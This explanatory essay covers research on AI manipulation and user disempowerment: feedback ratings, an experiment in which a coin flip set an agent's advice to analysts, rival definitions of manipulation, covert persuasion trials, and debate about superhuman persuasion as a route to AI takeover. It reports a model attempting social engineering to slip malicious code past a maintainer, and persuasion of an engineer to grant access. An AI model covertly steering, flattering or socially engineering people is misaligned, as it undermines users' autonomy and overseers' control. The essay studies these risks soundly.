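Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for every kind of distortion. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was much lower than average when users had acted against their values, but the method almost guarantees this result because the classifier treated regret as one sign of such actions.

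Williams and colleagues simulated the incentive behind feedback tampering, and this result adds evidence from real users. The result does not show that people prefer to be disempowered, because they rated whole conversations, never saw an alternative reply, and may have been grateful for some other part of the help.

Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training in place of a human judge, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger sets made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. The preference model did not favour such replies the way users appeared to, but it did not select against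 them either. The program that graded the replies was also noisy, and sometimes approved advice only because the reply ended with a phrase such as "but you know best".

Questionnaires can also miss harm to users. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, published in a scientific journal in September 2026, some chatbots secretly steered people towards bad choices. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 86.8 percent of those who discussed purchases with a chatbot that had only a hidden goal called it helpful, compared with 97.5 percent of those who used the neutral one. A company that measured only satisfaction would still have seen a popular product.

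In the rated sample, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, most sharply around June 2025, roughly when two new Claude models were released. But the increase was gradual, and it also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Sharma and colleagues do not choose one.

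### Advice decided by a coin flip

An experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, published in October 2026, could estimate what users would have decided without Claude, which conversation records cannot show. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences, and gave them data about a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members. Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to recommend whether to extend the programme to every farm or close it.

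The analysis required four choices to reach the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's description of the options, all of which a competent analyst could defend.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between the two groups | Compare levels, adjusting for other differences |
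| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the programme | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Extend the programme | Close it |

For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study.

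The main comparison is between participants whose agents leaned in opposite directions. On the four analytical choices, participants took the side the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This figure is a share of decisions, although Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, introduces it as 86 percent of participants. Switching the agent's lean towards an option raised the probability that participants chose it by 72 percentage points, from roughly 14 to 86 percent. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the random assignment of the agent's lean determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, participants would have chosen the same option whichever way the agent leaned, and the agent happened to agree with them half the time.

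Participants who had already taken a side still switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its view before the participant did in 77 percent of decisions, and that in 39 percent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the four earlier choices strongly influenced that recommendation. Knowing only which way the agent had leaned on those four, the researchers could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or close the programme, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common answer. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. The result is plausible because each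 choice changes the programme's estimated benefit, and the cooperative wanted a benefit above a certain size.

### Manipulation, over-reliance or justified trust

The agent used no guilt, false urgency or invented facts. It made an honest case for one option but seldom explained why another expert might prefer the alternative. The 2024 definition left unclear whether this kind of one-sided persuasion counts as manipulation. In Google DeepMind's terms, the experiment found high efficacy, because the agent changed what people did, but little sign of the cues used to measure propensity.

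Participants were not told, however, that a coin flip had determined the agent's opinions. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence, Wright reports, but nobody suspected that the opinions were assigned. An analyst can rely on an adviser's arguments, or on the fact that a competent adviser holds the opinion. The coin flip made the agent's opinion worthless as evidence but did not weaken its arguments. Herdağdelen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Telling some participants about the coin flip in advance would help distinguish the two, because those who had weighed the arguments should still follow them about as often.

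The result is also hard to call over-reliance, because researchers usually use that term for accepting wrong advice, and here both options were acceptable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a clear case of over-reliance, from five experiments with 3,132 people in which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. People with access to the advice were right about a third as often as people without it, almost never declined to answer, and were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

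The argument that trust in the agent was justified is that it did the technical work well. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But the group without AI contained only 11 people, who had chosen to work that way, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), so the figures may reflect who they were as much as which tools they used. Even if the agent can be trusted to write correct code, that is no reason to let it decide whose farms count most.

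The experiment is best described as showing that analysts defer to the agent on questions of judgement. A single analyst may lose little by deferring on a close call, but the danger is greater when many analysts defer to the same model. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If a hundred teams used it and reached the same conclusion, readers would see a hundred confirmations when there was something closer to one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the company's summary, therefore treats the result as a problem for human oversight of AI. A person who signs off an agent's work is a weak check if the agent has already made the decisions.

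It is uncertain how far the result extends to other experts, because the participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study, observed 20 professionals doing a data-science assessment with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but produced more invalid solutions, and the experts more often slowed down to check. Checking could reveal mistakes in that task, but it would not have told the analysts in Anthropic's experiment which option to choose, because both were defensible.

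### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

People's failure to mention the AI agent is weaker evidence than it seems that they were unaware of its influence. Someone asked why she weighted every farm equally will normally give a reason and may not say who suggested it, just as she might not if the suggestion came from a colleague. The pattern also occurs without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it, while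 the estate agents mostly credited their own judgement. Anthropic's result does establish that a company or a regulator cannot find out how much an AI agent shaped a decision by reading the human's written justification.

### The rule in Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a long document published in January 2026 that describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. Under this constitution, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate methods such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Anthropic adds, as a rule of thumb, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Businesses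 that build products on Claude cannot switch off users' protection against manipulation that goes against their interests, such as false urgency.

Most of this resembles El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. They had dropped hiddenness as a requirement, and the rule of thumb brings it back as a warning sign.

Neither of Anthropic's studies measures whether Claude obeys this rule. In the example of the forgotten birthday, Claude believed its diagnosis, used no trick, and answered the question, so it could comfortably disclose everything it was doing. The reply probably doesn't break the rule on manipulation, but the disempowerment study would flag it. Other parts of the constitution are closer to what Sharma and colleagues measured. Anthropic wants Claude to express no more confidence than it has, offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking.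 It accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse that reliance on reflection. The man who hates writing apologies would meet that condition, though the study's ratings might count his reliance against Claude. The condition is much harder to check, since a transcript seldom records what someone would think on reflection.

The agent in the advice experiment used only honest arguments, as the rule requires, but it was not balanced because the researchers had told it to take a side. It would also have had trouble with the rule of thumb because, although it could easily have disclosed that a coin flip had determined its opinion, doing so would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest an agent that gives the best argument for each option or asks for the user's view first, which amounts to applying the constitution's norms on autonomy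 more strictly.

### What happened next, and who gets to look

Neither study follows users after the conversation or task ends. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual disempowerment are probably too low, because a woman who breaks with her sister and regrets it six months later is unlikely to go back and tell Claude. The classifier's false positives could inflate the counts. Sharma and colleagues propose interviews, randomised trials and research that follows users across many conversations.

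Such trials are feasible. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 1,222 participants AI help with tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, then took it away. After about ten minutes of help, people did worse on their own and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The disempowerment study deliberately treats later effects on ability, like this one, as a separate subject. To test judgement in a comparable way, researchers might ask Anthropic's analysts to make similar choices a month later without an agent, and check whether they still held the agent's opinions.

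The other objection is that Anthropic is studying its own product. It chose the questions and used its own models to classify the conversations, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the same conversations. But the company published unflattering results, including the high ratings for disempowering conversations and the rise during 2025. Sharma and colleagues released their classification prompts so that other companies could use them. Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, though only after 17 participants had started.

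Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a later pilot in which Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design a study using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received aggregate results and never saw the conversations, while Anthropic carried out the privacy and legal reviews, according to Webull. Imperial College London audited the privacy arrangements. The groups could therefore study questions that Anthropic might not have asked, but they relied on the company's systems for their results.

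## The definitions compared on the same examples

Outside researchers who get access to a company's conversations still have to decide which ones count as manipulation. The definitions published since 2021 would give them different totals, often because of a single clause. Six invented cases show where the definitions part:

- The picture. A stop-smoking app's chatbot shows a smoker a genuine photograph of a diseased lung, and she gives up. Training rewards the chatbot when users quit.
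- The ferry. A chatbot misreads a timetable and tells a man that a ferry runs on Sundays. He loses a day of his holiday. Nobody rates the reply, and it has no effect on the chatbot's reward.
- The companion. A companion chatbot tells a user that it is trying to make her feel guilty about logging off, and that it won't speak to her tomorrow if she does. She resents this but stays for another hour. Training rewards long chats.
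- The fund. A bank instructs its chatbot to sell a risky fund. The chatbot tells a customer only true things, all of them advantages of the risky fund or drawbacks of a steadier one, and she moves her savings. Sales play no part in its training.
- The diet. A chatbot gives a man accurate reasons to eat more healthily, and he develops an eating disorder. His response has no effect on its reward.
- The business plan. Users' ratings have taught a chatbot to praise people. It calls a man's weak business plan brilliant, and he gives it a thumbs up.

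The table applies five tests to these cases. Carroll and colleagues did not settle on a definition, so their column lists which of their four parts are present. Intent is rarely clear from a single conversation, so the column lists it only for the fund, where the chatbot is working towards a stated goal. The column for Akbulut and colleagues shows what they would record in their count of eight manipulative cues, and the last column covers the first of the two bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

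| Case | Kenton and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Article 5, first ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Yes | Incentive | Probably not | No cue, unless it exaggerates the danger | No |
| Ferry | No | Harm | Yes, read literally | No cue | No |
| Companion | Yes | Incentive, perhaps harm | Unclear | Appeal to guilt | No, unless serious harm is likely |
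| Fund | No | Covertness, probably intent, perhaps harm | Probably | No cue | Only if a significant loss is likely |
| Diet | No | Harm | No | No cue | No |
| Business plan | Yes | Incentive, covertness, perhaps harm | Yes | No cue | Only if a significant loss is likely |

No two columns match. The diet example comes closest to agreement because it is not manipulation under any of the definitions, although the man in it suffers the worst injury of the six examples.

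### The clauses behind the disagreements

The benefit condition explains the results for both the ferry and the fund in the first column. The ferry is an error, which Kenton and colleagues wanted to separate from manipulation. The fund result is harder to accept, because if the bank began training its chatbot on sales, the same words to the same customer could become manipulation, although nothing would have changed for her. Kenton and colleagues' alternative reading, in which the response serves a goal the model has acquired, might cover the fund, but only if following a company's instructions counts as such a goal.

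Whether a graphic cigarette warning counts as manipulation depends on what one thinks a shocking image does to a person's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' definition includes such images, while El-Sayed and colleagues would probably exclude them because emotions can carry relevant information. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that graphic warnings are manipulative, but they point out that the warnings tell people nothing new, which makes El-Sayed and colleagues' reasoning harder to apply. A smoker who already knows the risks learns no facts from the photograph, though it may help her give those risks proper weight. Whether it improves or damages her decision is an empirical question about smokers that a definition can't settle.

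In the companion example, the user knows exactly what the chatbot is doing, so a definition that requires covertness excludes the case. Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion, although she could have closed the app. Kenton and colleagues' clause about pressure fits the case well. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition has no such clause, but their list of manipulative strategies includes both guilt and threats, so a reviewer using the definition and a reviewer using the list could reach opposite conclusions about the same reply.

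The fund is the hardest case to judge from a transcript. Its details resemble the finance materials of Akbulut and colleagues, where £1,000 in the steady fund might gain about £80 in a good year and lose about £20 in a bad one, while the same amount in the risky fund might gain or lose £250 or more. If good and bad years were equally likely and these figures were exact, the steady fund would earn an average of £30 a year and the risky fund would average no gain. A chatbot could omit all of this and still truthfully say that the risky fund looks for the next Apple while it is still small, and that nobody doubles their money overnight in the steady fund.

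Both points come from cards that the control group could read, so the baseline for measuring manipulation contained something close to what El-Sayed and colleagues call cherry-picking. It was a mild form, since everyone in the experiment had also seen the figures for gains and losses. But the cue count would give both the cards and the bank's chatbot a score of zero.

For Carroll and colleagues, too, true statements can be manipulative. They give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. By contrast, El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded by good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal. The reasons don't mention the child's allergy, and the person doesn't know about it. They treat this as rational persuasion with a bad outcome. The bank's customer also lacks a relevant fact, but her chatbot had the figures and left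 them out. A definition of manipulative *outputs* does not mention what information the system had.

The business plan example shows how much of its underlying definition a measure can leave out. Insincere praise misrepresents the plan and makes the man's next decision worse, so it fits the 2024 definition. It also earned a reward by giving him a false belief, so it fits Kenton and colleagues' definition. But none of the eight cues covers flattery. Article 5 might apply if he borrows against his house, even though nobody intended the chatbot to flatter him. It does not apply if he shows the plan to his sister and forgets about it, however many other people the chatbot flatters in the same way.

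The four parts also don't distinguish the ferry case from the diet case. Both count only as "harm", although one man received false information and the other received good advice. Carroll and colleagues did not include truth among their parts, so a definition built from them would need to add it.

### Why the critical level needs separate treatment

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for manipulation has no column in the table because it grades what a model could do to many people, and each case is a single conversation. The cases can at most suggest what to test. One misread timetable would be evidence only of carelessness with timetables. If experiments showed that a model could reliably move large numbers of customers into unsuitable investments, that would be evidence of a dangerous ability, whether the model used lies, selected facts or sound arguments.

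The diet example could therefore matter more to this threshold than the companion example. A model that could persuade large numbers of people to do things that make them ill might reach the critical level because of that harm, while an unpleasant hour with a chatbot would hardly count towards it.

### How intent, covertness and benefit changed between papers

Philosophers' definitions of manipulation required intent and covertness. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues replaced both requirements with benefit to the agent, which Carroll and colleagues later broadened to incentives.

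El-Sayed and colleagues removed all three from their definition in 2024, though not from the discussion around it. They describe rational persuasion as involving an intention on the sender's part, and they quote a definition of deception as inducing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". The false answer about the ferry is not deception under the quoted definition, because it served no other outcome. It can still be manipulation under their own definition, because it misrepresents information. A plain mistake can thus manipulate someone without deceiving them. This is odd because they introduce deception as the special case of manipulation that works through false beliefs, and the mistake works that way too.

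Akbulut and colleagues restored the word "deliberately" in 2026. They say they ground their definition in the 2024 paper, but they describe manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, and deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. Their definitions exclude the ferry example, because misreading a timetable is a mistake.

Their measurement does not test the new requirement that manipulation be deliberate. A language model counts the cues in each reply, and a deliberate appeal to fear may read exactly like one that the chatbot picked up from its training data. This hardly matters for the chatbot with manipulative instructions, because the researchers supplied the intention in the prompt. It matters more for the chatbot that had only a goal, because nobody had asked for the cues it used. Whether those cues were manipulation under the 2026 definition depends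 on whether a language model can act deliberately, which is the question that Kenton and colleagues had designed their definition to avoid.

Covertness also returns in Akbulut and colleagues' description of rational persuasion, which they write relies on transparent goals. Both of their chatbots hid their goals, so by that description neither was engaged in rational persuasion, even in replies made up entirely of sound evidence. The cue count also leaves out covertness, so a reply with a hidden aim and no cues scores zero for manipulation even though it doesn't meet the paper's description of rational persuasion.

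Benefit, which suits models that learn from approval better than chatbots that follow a company's instructions, has not returned as a requirement.

### Persuasion by sheer quantity of facts

All these definitions assume that one can tell whether reasons or something else changed a person's mind. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, makes this harder to tell. Simon (2026) summarises the main results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Nineteen language models discussed several hundred political issues with more than 42,000 people in the UK and moved their attitudes by an average of around 10 points on a 100-point scale. The conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than a single written message, depending on the model.

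The models persuaded people mostly with information. Instructing a model to pack its answers with facts worked well, and additional training for persuasion helped more than using a bigger model. Tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics did little. Rational persuasion is supposed to consist of relevant facts, but the study also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

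Suppose a chatbot arguing for rent control makes twelve claims, three of them false. Under the 2024 definitions, the nine true claims fit rational persuasion and the three false ones fit manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues allow for such mixtures, but classifying the result requires knowing which claims persuaded the listener, and even the listener probably doesn't know.

Even if all twelve claims were true, a listener couldn't check them during the conversation and might take their number as a sign that the case is strong. That shortcut is sensible with a human opponent, who has had to find the facts, but much worse with a program that could produce twelve equally good claims for the other side just as quickly. If the shortcut is what changes people's minds, then presenting many accurate facts exploits a heuristic and meets the second condition of the 2024 definition. An experiment could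 test this by replacing half the claims with true but irrelevant ones. If people changed their views just as much, they would be responding to the number of claims.

Requiring accuracy helps with part of this, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories, presumably because few accurate facts support such theories. It would not help the bank's customer, because her chatbot never said anything false.

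### Eight weeks of covert argument and one open conversation

If manipulation works because it is concealed, a chatbot that argues in secret for weeks should be very persuasive. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used a chatbot app built for the study. Everyone used it normally for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Another group kept the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

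*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the outcome as a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The covert campaign moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert effect could easily be zero, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, it was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test.

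Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up with the covert chatbot. It appeared in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When it did come up, the chatbot's sentences naming the policy ran to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

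The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain why they had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the effect for the whole group but less than a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received over twice as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

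The experiment cannot show how much concealment weakens an argument, because the two treatments also differed in length, frequency and timing. A side test suggests that attention matters. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or followed a prompt much like the covert one and leaned in favour. The slant moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject, although the comparison with basic income is only rough because the topic and questions were different.

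"Open" here means that the persuasion was obvious. People rated the openly arguing chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than others rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. The covert group's rating was only 0.13 higher than that of people with the ordinary chatbot, but the difference was large enough to detect. The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the app or keep using it. The researchers see this as a commercial reason for companies not to try covert persuasion. It might well deter a company that wants to keep its customers, but it would be less of a deterrent to a government that controls a popular chatbot.

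### What makes influence effective and what makes it wrong

In these experiments, influence grew with the amount of information and the attention people gave it. Philosophers object to other features of manipulation, such as concealment, falsehood or the exploitation of someone's weakness. These features can increase influence, as when a false claim makes an argument more convincing, but they do not always do so. In Google DeepMind's experiment, people exposed to appeals to guilt and fear were less likely to change their beliefs.

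A rough calculation with the basic income figures shows how much they can differ. Suppose a company with a million users ran the covert campaign and moved the vote by 1 point, a net change of 10,000 votes. To get the same change from open conversations, at 21 points each, the company would need about 48,000 users, just under 5 percent of the total, to have one. The effect on the election would be equal. But the covert campaign would have tried to steer a million people without their knowledge, and the roughly 990,000 whose votes stayed the same would also have a complaint. The users in the open conversations could see what the chatbot was doing and argue back.

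Judged by effect per person, the open conversation is about twenty times as dangerous. That measure is reasonable if the worry is who wins the election, but it doesn't show whom the company has wronged. Judging the methods only by whether they are open would also be a mistake, because an open argument can still be unfair. The covert chatbot often argued for basic income without mentioning any drawbacks, and an open advocate could do the same.

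This is also why the size of an effect is weak evidence of whether people were manipulated or have grounds for complaint. To measure how much the objectionable part of a message contributes to its effect, researchers would need to vary only that part. In the basic income study, they could have had the chatbot give two groups the same 54-word argument and tell only one group that it had been instructed to change their minds.

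### Superhuman persuasion and its sceptics

Two recent positions on AI persuasion depend heavily on which of these definitions one uses. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI systems may soon be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, and that this ability is central to many of the earliest and most probable ways AI could take over. Linch also expects that, even without a takeover, very persuasive systems could spread false beliefs or lock in people's values before they have thought them through.

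Linch uses "persuasion" for a loose family of skills at influencing what people believe, want, feel or notice. It includes lies, emotional pressure, true but misleading facts and sycophancy, so the companion, the fund and the business plan all count. Influence counts whether or not it is hidden, and whoever it benefits. The superhuman persuaders Linch has in mind would be substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, but they need not work like hypnotists. One of the skills is changing what people expect of each other. For example, convincing each general that all the others support a coup may lead them all to join it, making the belief true.

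Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, wants to distinguish persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. The distinction is valuable because a chatbot that uses good evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory differs in kind from one that commits fraud. But the companion fits neither category, since it gives its user no reasons and doesn't deceive her. The distinction also treats fact-heavy persuasion as legitimate more readily than the accuracy results justify.

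Simon also argues that changing minds is harder outside an experiment, where a persuader first has to get people's attention and the new opinion has to last. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but it is hardly a new kind of power. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon sees a greater danger in the slow erosion of trust in institutions.

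Tadepalli and Linch agree more about current systems than their titles suggest, since both doubt that the advantage AI shows in experiments has carried over to the real world. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) places today's systems between expert and the best human persuaders in the laboratory, but between an average person and a professional outside it. One reason for the lower estimate is that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models at about the usual rate for office work, far more slowly than software engineering has. This fits Tadepalli's observation that the advantage has not shown up in politics.

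The disagreement is about what happens next and whose mind has to be changed. Simon's bottlenecks are a strong argument about elections, and the basic income experiment supports it, since most users never raised the subject. The argument is weaker for takeover, because a system seeking more freedom might need to persuade only one engineer rather than get the attention of millions of voters. That engineer already works with the system every day and asks it about the very thing that needs approval. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment were in roughly that position, and they usually sided with their agent.

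The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an early example of a model trying to manipulate someone. During the institute's own testing, a model working on a cybersecurity task used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute cautions that such incidents do not show how effective AI influence is, but this one does show that an attempt at manipulation no longer requires a human to plan it.

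Linch's case also has gaps. It extrapolates from systems within the human range to systems far beyond it, and no experiment has tested the step from persuasion to takeover. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated. Such a broad definition also makes it harder to choose a defence. Fact-checking helps against lies, but it does little against true but selective claims and nothing against a sound argument for a dangerous request.

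A company can protect an engineer from all of these by requiring a second person, preferably someone who has not talked to the model, to approve any new access the model gets. Nobody would want to shield voters from persuasion in general, so protecting them still requires someone to draw the line that Simon defends.
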